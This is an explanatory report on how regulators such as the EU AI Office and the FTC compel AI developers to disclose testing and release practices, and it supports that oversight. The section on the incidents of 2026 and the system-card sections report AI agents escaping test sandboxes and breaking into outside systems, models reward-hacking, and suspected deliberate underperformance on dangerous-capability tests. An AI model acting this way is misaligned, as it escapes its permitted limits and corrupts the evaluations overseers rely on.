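# Compulsory Inquiries into Safety Practices across AI Developers

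## What an inquiry across AI developers is

In a cross-developer inquiry, a public body asks several AI developers the same questions about a practice and compares their answers. The practice may be how a company tests a new model, how its own staff use the model before the public can, or how it decides to release the model. An inquiry is compulsory when the law requires the companies to answer. The European Commission started one in August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It wrote to more than thirty companies. Its questions concerned the safety and security of AI models, and copyright, according to the French financial site Boursorama (2026).

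Regulators in other fields have long used this kind of instrument. Competition authorities study whole industries without accusing any one firm, usually in what is called a "market study". Other names include sectoral inquiries in the EU, market inquiries in South Africa and fact-finding surveys in Japan (Competition Policy International, 2022). The OECD distinguishes such studies from "an investigation into a potential breach of competition law". A cross-developer inquiry applies the same idea to AI safety. It examines a safety practice across developers and can begin even if no company has done anything wrong.

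### Five ways of getting answers from a company

| Instrument | Who starts it | Does it need suspicion? | Does refusal carry a penalty? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-developer inquiry | A public body | No | Usually; it depends on the power behind the request | A comparison of practices, often in a public report |
| Targeted investigation | An enforcement agency | Usually | Yes, often by way of a court order | A lawsuit, a settlement, a fine or a closed file |
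| Standing reporting duty | A legislature, by statute | No; a date or an event triggers each report | Yes | A stream of filings |
| Audit | The company, a customer or a regulator | No | Yes under a statute; otherwise only what the contract provides | An opinion on whether one company meets a stated criterion |
| Voluntary questionnaire | Anyone | No | No | Answers from the willing |

In a targeted investigation, an agency tries to establish whether a named company has broken the law. The investigation is still targeted if it covers several companies. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a person familiar with the matter cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC can also issue 6(b) orders, which are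 suited to cross-developer inquiries and require a company to file a special report answering set questions. The FTC (2025) describes 6(b) studies as wide-ranging and without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders are still compulsory, and a company that ignores a notice of default for thirty days becomes liable for a penalty for each further day.

An inquiry can lead to an investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company that answers the Commission's questions may therefore be supplying the first evidence in a case against itself, and its lawyers will draft the answers with that in mind.

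Standing reporting duties require companies to report events as they arise. US drug makers must file certain agreements with the FTC within ten business days of concluding them, and the agency neither approves nor rejects them. Such duties are limited because each filing covers a single event. The AI Act obliges developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Virkkunen said that the reports had come in but that her staff still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the office asked how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since corrected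 their practices.

An audit checks a company against a criterion that someone has already written. Where there is no agreed standard for testing, an auditor can check little more than whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the written policy that states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached. A developer with a lax framework therefore passes easily. An inquiry across developers doesn't need a criterion to start, and it may produce one.

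Voluntary questionnaires are quick and cheap, but the companies with the most to hide can leave them unanswered. The Commission seems to have run into this problem in the summer of 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report, the Commission considered the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and demanded more.

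### From a trained model to its release

A regulator that wants to ask about testing has to know when a developer tests, and what papers and files each step leaves behind.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, during which the developer saves intermediate copies, called checkpoints. Staff test these checkpoints to see what the model can do and whether it has developed unwanted behaviors. The developer ends up with training logs, a list of checkpoints and many test scores. Much of this material is informal because engineers produce it to guide the training rather than for outside readers.

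Internal deployment often comes next. The company's own staff or systems start to use the model, for example to write code, sometimes with access to sensitive parts of the network. The records from this stage are the approval for internal use (if any was required), a list of the people and systems with access, logs of the model's actions, and tickets for any problems. Outsiders see very little of this stage. The main public document is the system card, in which a developer reports test results and safeguards, and it appears only at release. Full pre-deployment testing takes place before any use, internal or public. If a company lets its staff use an untested model for two months and then examines it closely before release, it has left a gap that its system card may not show.

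Developers run the final tests on the version they mean to release. These tests produce a test plan, transcripts, scores and, under most safety frameworks, a written judgement on whether the model has reached a threshold. An inquiry needs the exact model version and settings along with each result. A score from an earlier checkpoint may not hold for the released model, and whether a test measures the model's capabilities or its safeguards depends on whether the safeguards were switched off or on.

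External evaluators, people or bodies outside the developer, may also test the model. Virkkunen described this as a duty under the AI Act for very capable models. The developer then holds the contract, the agreed scope and the evaluator's findings, but the evaluator may be the only one to know how it configured the test environment. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers after three months that its setup was faulty can tell a customer if that customer's tests ran on it. The commentary points to the change logs that software teams keep for live systems as the example to follow. These logs record which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed.

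The next step is the release decision, which is the recorded decision to make the model available outside the company. A full record would include the evidence, the conditions, the names of those who approved and any objections. A system card covers the evidence much better than how the decision was made. After release, the developer monitors the model, which produces usage logs, reports of misuse, incident reports and a history of updates. Any of these may lead the developer to reopen the decision.

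Real companies do not always follow this order. Internal use can begin before the final tests, and an external evaluator can still be working on release day. Dates therefore matter as much as results, and so does how long a developer keeps its test records. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems. A developer that deletes its transcripts after a month could not carry out such a review, even if a regulator ordered it.

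### The incidents of 2026

These questions became urgent in July 2026. In the middle of the month an OpenAI agent (a program in which a model acts on its own over many steps) escaped the confined environment where the company was testing it and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation during tests. In August Meta disclosed a similar case, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reported. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular, a firm that tests models for all four companies, traced these disclosures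 to a single issue in its own tests. The Hugging Face attack was a separate failure inside OpenAI. Late in September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure comes from unnamed sources, and Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reported their caveat that most of the results are not public and involve no known tangible harm.

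### Why study a practice that several companies share

A single company's answer is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Suppose a developer states that it gives external evaluators ten working days with a new model. Whether that is generous depends on what other developers allow, and most of them do not publish it. Project DISCO, a technology-policy blog, says the value of the FTC's 6(b) studies lies in this access to non-public information. A regulator with a dozen answers can see the usual length, the spread, and which company is far from the rest.

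Comparison can also expose a weakness that no single company is able to see. The Irregular case is a clear example. Irregular told the developers in late July, but the companies disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks, and the public took them for unrelated breakouts. Constantin points out that tracing the incidents to one badly configured test environment makes them evidence about how companies manage a supplier, rather than about what four laboratories' models can do. A regulator who had asked all four companies who runs their external tests, and who checks that the environment is sealed, would have found the same name in all four answers. That discovery did not strictly require compulsion, since journalists had already linked Irregular to three of the companies in August. Legal powers would have helped more with questions the press could not settle, such as how many other customers'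 tests had run in the faulty environment.

Some problems also involve a whole industry rather than one firm. The OECD makes this point about competition, where high barriers to entry can harm consumers even though nobody has broken a rule, and the remedy may require legislation. If every developer depends on the same two or three evaluators, or gives them too little time because rivals do the same, investigating one company will not fix the problem.

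A regulator may also use an inquiry to help set a standard. The International Competition Network (2009), an association of competition authorities, found that its members used market studies, among other things, to develop their thinking on future regulation. An AI regulator that wants to require "adequate" testing before internal deployment has to know what testing developers already do, what it costs and what results it produces. Once three companies follow a practice, the others will find it hard to argue that it cannot be done.

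### The case against

These inquiries take a lot of work on both sides. The FTC's October demands ran to more than fifty pages each, Curi reported, and they went to only two companies. With thirty companies, officials have thirty sets of answers to read, and engineers at each company collect documents when they could be testing models. The burden is heaviest for small developers. Officials can ease it by matching the questions to each developer's duties. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent additional questions to providers of systemic-risk models, asking about the extra duties they have because of their models' capabilities or reach.

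Delay is harder to fix. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Eleven weeks later, Virkkunen said that all the companies had replied and that her officials were still analysing the answers. A developer can release a new model in that time, so the findings then describe how it tested the old one. Anyone can also justify postponing decisions while an inquiry is pending. The Commission partly avoided this by asking OpenAI and Anthropic further questions before it had finished the general round.

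An inquiry can also mistake common practice for adequate practice. If an authority had surveyed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in June 2026, it would have learned that all four used a specialist outside firm to test their models' hacking abilities, in an environment that should have had no way out to the internet. The fault lay in this shared practice, although it would have looked sound and consistent. An authority can guard against this mistake by asking for evidence that a practice works, such as the failures it caught and those it missed, as well as a description of it. Publishing an average can also do harm, because a developer that tests for longer than its rivals learns that it could stop doing so.

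Even an honest company can report only the incidents it knows about. Virkkunen said that developers sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing, and SC Media's commentary notes that two of the organisations affected in Anthropic's cases had not noticed anything until someone told them. Incident counts from a questionnaire therefore include only detected incidents, and the company with the best monitoring may well report the most.

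### The stages of an inquiry

A handbook from the International Competition Network divides a market study into choosing a subject, planning, dealing with the parties concerned, collecting and analysing information, and securing an outcome. An inquiry across AI developers has seven stages: power, recipients, questions, answers, checks, findings and use.

The public body first needs a law that lets it demand information and that sets out who must answer, on what subjects, and what happens if they refuse. It then chooses whom to question. A wide group like the Commission's shows the range of practice, while a handful of the most capable developers lets the same staff ask deeper questions. One company may use "external evaluation" to mean six weeks of work by a specialist firm and another to mean an afternoon with a consultant, so the answers can be compared only if the questions use common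 definitions and cover a common period.

Companies submit their answers and supporting documents by a deadline, which they often try to extend. Officials check the answers against internal records, published system cards and what outsiders know. The FTC reportedly also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations, which would give it a second account of the same events. The body draws its findings from the checked answers, then either names companies or publishes only ranges and totals. The FTC may publish parts of what it collects where disclosure serves the public interest. Depending on what the findings contain, they may go into guidance, a technical standard or a proposal for a new law, and a company whose answers compared badly with the others may face a targeted investigation.

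## What developers already publish about testing and release

A regulator can learn a good deal about testing before using any legal power. The largest developers publish their safety frameworks and system cards for their major models, and several outside groups grade these documents. Some US states now require developers to publish part of this material. Officials who read the public record first can leave out questions a company has already answered.

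### The newest system cards compared

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new top models in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, and has chapters on internal deployment, capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its two releases as one model with two sets of safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic both state which risk thresholds their models have reached, but they define the thresholds differently. OpenAI's safety framework has levels called High and Critical. The blogger Zvi reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI concluded the Astra model is at Critical for cybersecurity, and at High for both biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research. Anthropic's framework separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1)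 from help with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2.

The difference matters most for AI research. OpenAI gives the model set tasks, such as finding out why an experiment failed or cutting the time it takes to train a small language model. Anthropic assesses whether AI has doubled the company's own pace of development. Zvi notes that the research group Epoch AI rates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equal in general capability. Yet OpenAI's model crossed the company's self-improvement threshold, while Anthropic decided that its own model had not crossed the corresponding one. Some of this gap, perhaps all of it, could come from the different measures, so the verdicts alone don't show that OpenAI's model is further along.

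The version tested can also differ from the one released. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, worked with an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. Anthropic disclosed that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one, according to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the guardrails against cyberattacks that public versions have. The model broke into a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Because the guardrails were off, that result measures the model's capabilities rather than its safeguards.

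Both companies name external evaluators. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested Anthropic's model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's card includes work by AISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Sequitur Research, and some of it conflicts with the company's own results. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests, while Sequitur found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the model noticed the tests and deliberately underperformed. The conflict is public, and an official could ask OpenAI how it resolved the conflict before release.

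A list of evaluators does not show how long each one had the model. Both companies use phrases like "we determined" and "we treat" in their summary judgements, so the judgements do not identify who approved the release. An inquiry would have to ask for the number of working days each evaluator had, the names of the people who approved the release, and the relevant dates.

According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Google DeepMind combines automated tests with attacks by specialist teams, and its Gemini documentation treats content safety and advanced capabilities separately. Kumari adds that much of the testing at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stays in-house. Meta also publishes cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns developers' documents into trading cards, puts Meta's Muse models next to those of the other three companies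 so readers can look for gaps in the reporting.

### The indices, and what a low score means

The quickest public comparison of developers such as xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral is a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its expert panel grades companies on the scale US universities use, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The table covers three of those domains and includes older overall grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

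| Developer | Overall, Dec. 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
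| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Overall scores barely changed at the top of the index, where Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, but fell sharply for xAI, from 1.17 to 0.65, and DeepSeek, from 1.02 to 0.47. Some of the change may come from the index itself, because the institute raised the number of indicators for current harms from seven to nine between the two editions.

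The experts can grade only what a company has published or told the institute in its survey, so a company that discloses little probably gets lower marks for its practice as well as for its openness. All four companies with an F for risk assessment also have a D or a D- for information sharing. DeepSeek may have received its F because it tests its models badly, or because it tests them reasonably well but publishes almost nothing.

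The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. For the December 2025 edition, its researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, each filed a report on one flagship model. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company loses points for what it doesn't disclose, whatever it does in private. IBM came first, which means it documents its Granite model well, but Granite could still be less safe than a model with a lower score.

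*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an unofficial summary by aicatnews, reports that companies averaged 40 points on the index, with xAI and Midjourney last. Another unofficial summary, FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), puts the previous average at 58. At least part of the drop reflects changes to the index rather than greater secrecy. The researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that finished last. The 2025 edition covers OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced.

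When a developer does not publish test results, outsiders can test the model themselves. The start-up Gray Swan measures how often models "reward hack", which means exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Google and OpenAI have the same grade for information sharing, so that grade would not have predicted the gap between their models. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, 2.3%, when Gray Swan tried to steer models with disguised malicious instructions. Outsiders can test only the models they can access, and their tests cannot establish what the developer knew when it decided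 to release.

### What the public documents leave out

Developers choose which test results to publish. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about external testing before release, OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It added that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 matches or beats two earlier models on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card". Under either wording, the developer could have run tests whose results it did not publish. Outsiders can only infer how many such tests there are and whether unfavourable results are more likely to be withheld.

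Published test results can combine earlier versions of a model with the final one. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture that included the final model and two partly trained snapshots, according to Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic disclosed the mixture, but a regulator would need separate results for each snapshot to see whether the behaviour increased or decreased during training.

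These documents can change after release. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised the alignment section six days later. The change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists an added warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On the day GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI also softened a passage on self-improvement. In Zvi's paraphrase, the passage first described self-improvement as something that is coming, and then as something that might happen one day. A public change log is good practice, but the relevant text for an inquiry into a release decision is the version the decision-makers had in front of them. Some models have no full card. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra under an addendum to the Astra card.

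Limits on external evaluators are easier to document because evaluators and journalists have described them. METR evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR noted that the other reports on its website had not required such approval. OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked. A company may also judge an evaluator's findings itself. In its card of 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a hole in its test environment to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

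Internal deployment is the largest gap in what developers publish. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a chapter on it, but a model kept inside the company gets no card if its developer writes them only for releases. In November 2026 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told journalists that some unreleased models surpassed everything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research and were harder to control in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that some might never be released. Anthropic said that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk.

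The same interviews are the best public evidence of internal dissent. More than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions described debates about whether to confine future models to the laboratory or to stop training more advanced ones. Because these accounts concern future models, they don't establish that anyone inside a company has objected to a particular release, or that the company left the objection out of its card. Both are likely inferences at firms where thousands of people work on the product.

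It is also an inference that companies waive requirements. A company can skip a test that its own framework calls for, and an outsider who has only the finished card may never know. The closest documented dispute is about Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 stayed below its threshold for AI research. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Zvi argues that Anthropic could not confidently make that judgement given this estimate. The objection has some force because the range extends well past a doubling, but the central estimate is just under a doubling, and METR's figure refers to a different model that Anthropic uses internally. The documents behind the decision would show how close it was and whether anyone disagreed.

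### When secrecy from the public is no reason for secrecy from a regulator

Some of this material should stay private. A collection of prompts that got past a model's biology safeguards would help future attackers. Test questions lose their value once they are online, because developers may train later models on them, knowingly or not. These are weak reasons to withhold the material from a regulator that can store documents safely. OpenAI let AISI test a model without its cyber guardrails, and a written test report is much less dangerous than that. But AISI is a technical partner that cannot fine anyone, so a company may be more guarded with an enforcement agency.

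Developers have a fair reason to keep training methods and costs from competitors as trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI guard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs, and a detailed account of training could help those rivals too. Companies already share sensitive information with evaluators under confidentiality agreements, as OpenAI did with METR. Anthropic's September card links to a redacted version of its Risk Report, the company's longer assessment of what its models could do. A regulator could reasonably ask for the full version under similar protection.

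Security is the strongest reason to withhold information even from officials. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), passwords and live network plans would do great damage if they leaked from a government server, and an inquiry into testing and release has little need for them. It can ask how a company isolates its test environment, and who checks it, without collecting anything that would help someone break in.

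Companies also withhold information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. OpenAI's communications staff had a role in approving METR's report, which suggests that the company was considering its reputation as well as protecting technical information. Details such as a staff member's objection, a skipped test or an evaluator's short deadline are usually of no use to an attacker or a competitor, so a company can seldom cite security or trade secrets as grounds for withholding them from a regulator. They are also the details that its system card is least likely to include.

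## Studies and investigations by the US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to disclose details that a system card leaves out, such as who approved a release or how long an evaluator had with the model. The FTC enforces US consumer protection and competition law, and Congress has given it no special responsibility for AI. The FTC can study an industry with 6(b) orders or look for violations with civil investigative demands. It has run two 6(b) studies of AI developers, but it used civil investigative demands to investigate the escaped agents of 2026.

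### How a 6(b) study works

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, a power dating from 1914, lets the FTC require companies to file "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about their organisation, business, conduct, practices and management. Apart from banks and some carriers, it covers nearly every company whose business affects commerce. The practices it covers include testing a model and letting staff use one that is never released to the public. Because the reports can be annual, the FTC could ask the same developers the same questions every year, though its AI studies have each been a single round.

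The FTC's newest study illustrates the procedure well, though it does not concern AI safety. On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and gig workers' pay. The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

The commissioners vote on Section 6(b) orders before the FTC issues them. They approved the orders on personalized pricing and pay 2-0, under a formal resolution authorising compulsory process, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026).

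The choice of recipients limits what the study can find. The FTC had also asked about personalized pricing in 2024, but it sent its orders to eight intermediaries such as Mastercard and McKinsey (*Let's Try This Again*, a 2026 note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz). The agency now complains that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from them (National Law Review, *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*). An AI study that questioned only outside evaluators would have the same flaw, because evaluators seldom know how a developer decided to release a model.

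The pricing orders define "document" broadly, including chat messages, files on employees' own devices and conversations with chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A definition this broad would matter in a study of AI testing, because engineers may discuss a failed test in a chat channel long before anyone writes a report about it. Most of the orders' written questions go back to January 2023, and those on research projects to January 2021.

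Each company has 45 days after receiving the order to respond, and must discuss it with FTC staff on day 14. Most of the bargaining happens in that discussion. A company can explain which records it doesn't keep, offer a sample instead of a full set, or ask for more time, which the statute allows the FTC to grant. If the talks fail, the company can petition the Commission to limit or quash the order. The Commission itself rules on the petition, and the courts become involved only if the company still refuses to comply.

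A company official must swear to the finished report. If the company fails to file it, the FTC can sue, and daily penalties start after thirty days' notice. The 1914 Act set these at $100 a day, and inflation adjustments have since raised them to several hundred dollars. A large AI company could afford that indefinitely. The lawsuit puts more pressure on the company, since a judge can order it to answer and hold it in contempt if it doesn't.

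FTC staff then compare the answers and usually write a public report. The agency is not allowed to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so these reports tend to describe the companies as a group and give less detail about each one. The agency may also recommend new legislation to Congress.

### The ten-company threshold

The FTC questioned fewer than ten companies in each pricing study, and the Paperwork Reduction Act is probably the main reason. The Act requires a federal agency to get clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before putting identical questions to ten or more persons. The agency must publish its plans and take public comments twice.

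The FTC went through this process for a study of food marketing to children, which Congress requested in late 2005. In March 2006, the agency first asked for information voluntarily. Nine organisations and individuals replied, but the FTC wrote in the Federal Register (2007) that their comments contained very little data, so it decided to use 6(b) orders. It identified more than nine recipients and planned to address the orders to parent companies so that no subsidiary's figures would be left out.

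The first notice appeared in October 2006 and drew 27 comments, 16 of which were articles from one law review's symposium. In April 2007, nearly six months later, the FTC published its replies, applied for clearance and opened another month of comments. No company received questions until that summer, when the FTC sent orders to 44 companies. The report came out in July 2008.

The comments improved the study. The Mercatus Center, a research institute, warned that data on past advertising might be outdated because the industry had just adopted new rules for itself. The FTC agreed to ask for the new policies too, but kept the questions about past spending as a baseline for later comparisons. Two trade associations wrote that outside legal and financial help alone could cost a small company $25,000 and a larger one $50,000, and that some companies did not record their spending in the FTC's categories.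 An AI study could have a similar recordkeeping problem if it asked for the number of hours of external testing from a developer that tracks only contracts.

However, two rounds of comments give companies months of warning about what they will have to hand over, and the delay is a problem for a study of fast-moving technology. Agencies therefore have a strong incentive to limit a study to nine companies.

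In a small industry, the FTC may need OMB clearance even to question nine or fewer companies, because OMB's regulations presume that a set of questions addressed to all or most of an industry involves ten or more persons. If the FTC questioned every American company that builds the most capable models, a recipient could argue that the agency needed clearance even though it had written to only six or seven. The FTC could try to rebut the presumption or leave some developers out.

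An inquiry as large as the European Commission's, with more than thirty companies, would need clearance in any case. To avoid clearance, the FTC could send identical questions to no more than nine recipients, so it would have to choose which companies to leave out. The Future of Life Institute's index also covers nine developers, but three of them are Chinese and one is French, and an order is hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the United States. Evaluators such as METR and Irregular would also count towards the nine if they got the same questions as the developers, but might not if the FTC wrote a separate set for them.

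### How long the studies take

| Study | Orders sent | Companies | First findings published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food marketing to children | Summer 2007 | 44 | July 2008 |
| Social media and video streaming | December 2020 | 9 | September 2024 |
| AI partnerships | January 2024 | 5 | January 2025 |
| Pricing intermediaries | July 2024 | 8 | January 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | September 2025 | 7 | None known by December 2026 |
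| Personalised pricing and pay | October 2026 | 9 | Answers due mid-December 2026 |

The social media study is the worst example of delay. The FTC ordered nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to explain within 45 days how they collect and use personal data. The staff report, *A Look Behind the Screens*, came out three years and nine months after the orders, and much of it described the companies' practices in 2019 and 2020.

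A study meant to judge current AI models would be out of date long before then, since OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its top model in less than three months. Findings about things that change more slowly would stay accurate for longer. For example, who has the authority to stop a release, or how a developer chooses its evaluators, may stay the same through several generations of models.

The number of recipients does not explain the differences in how long the studies took. The food study had the most recipients of the six, and staff finished it about a year after the orders. The FTC asked mainly for spending figures in set categories, which are easier to add up than descriptions of how a company handles data. The 2024 pricing study produced results after six months, but these were short research summaries rather than a full report, and the FTC now dismisses them.

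### The two studies of AI developers

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to learn how the big cloud companies' investments in AI developers affected competition. According to the agency's announcement, the questions covered the investment contracts, the reasons for them, and their practical effects, including on decisions about new product releases. The FTC has therefore already required OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about releases, though it was studying their investors' influence and not safety.

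The January 2025 staff report described what the cloud companies had obtained, such as shares of revenue, rights to be consulted, and developers' commitments to spend much of the investment on the investor's computing services. It also discussed possible harm to competitors. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, considered the factual part useful. He objected to the pages in which staff "speculate" about effects on competition, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. A study of testing would invite the same dispute. Staff can report without much controversy that one developer gives evaluators four days and another gives them thirty, but a judgement that four days are too few is harder to defend from the developers' answers alone.

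The second study is closer to AI safety. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The seven orders went to six corporate groups, because Meta owns Instagram, and Anthropic was not among them.

The FTC asked how each company measures, tests and monitors for negative impacts before and after deployment. This covers what a company looked for and found while it could still change the product, and what it noticed once people were using it. If a harm appeared in use, staff can compare the two to see whether the company had tested for it and whether the test had missed it.

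The companies also had to explain how they reduce negative impacts, particularly on children, and how they develop and approve the characters that users talk to. Of the study's questions, the one about approving characters is the closest to a question about release decisions, although it concerns a chatbot's persona and not the underlying model. The FTC also asked how the companies inform users and parents about risks and how they enforce their own rules, such as age limits. The enforcement question is valuable because a company can easily write a rule and seldom apply it if no one checks.

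The study covers one kind of product and one group of users. Its announced questions do not concern cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that only a company's own staff can use. The FTC could use the same question structure to study those risks. Fifteen months after issuing the orders, the FTC appears to have published no findings, but that is well within the range of time its earlier studies took.

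### The investigation of 2026

A civil investigative demand rests on a different part of the FTC Act from a 6(b) order. The FTC must state in the demand which conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may violate. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and oral testimony from anyone who may have relevant information. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company doesn't face the daily penalty that applies to a 6(b) order.

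On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official described the investigation as industry-wide. It includes METR, the non-profit evaluator, which had analysed incidents for both OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC opened the investigation in the summer, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The incidents therefore can't have prompted the investigation, although they have clearly become a large part of it.

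The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cited a source who said the demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This combination suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies promised with what happened, since a gap between the two could support a case for deception. The source added that the agency planned to question top executives and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported OpenAI's reply that it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

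Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On the same day, Anthropic presented investors with its plans for a stock-market listing. In its filing, it warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how its models are designed. By 4 November, the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

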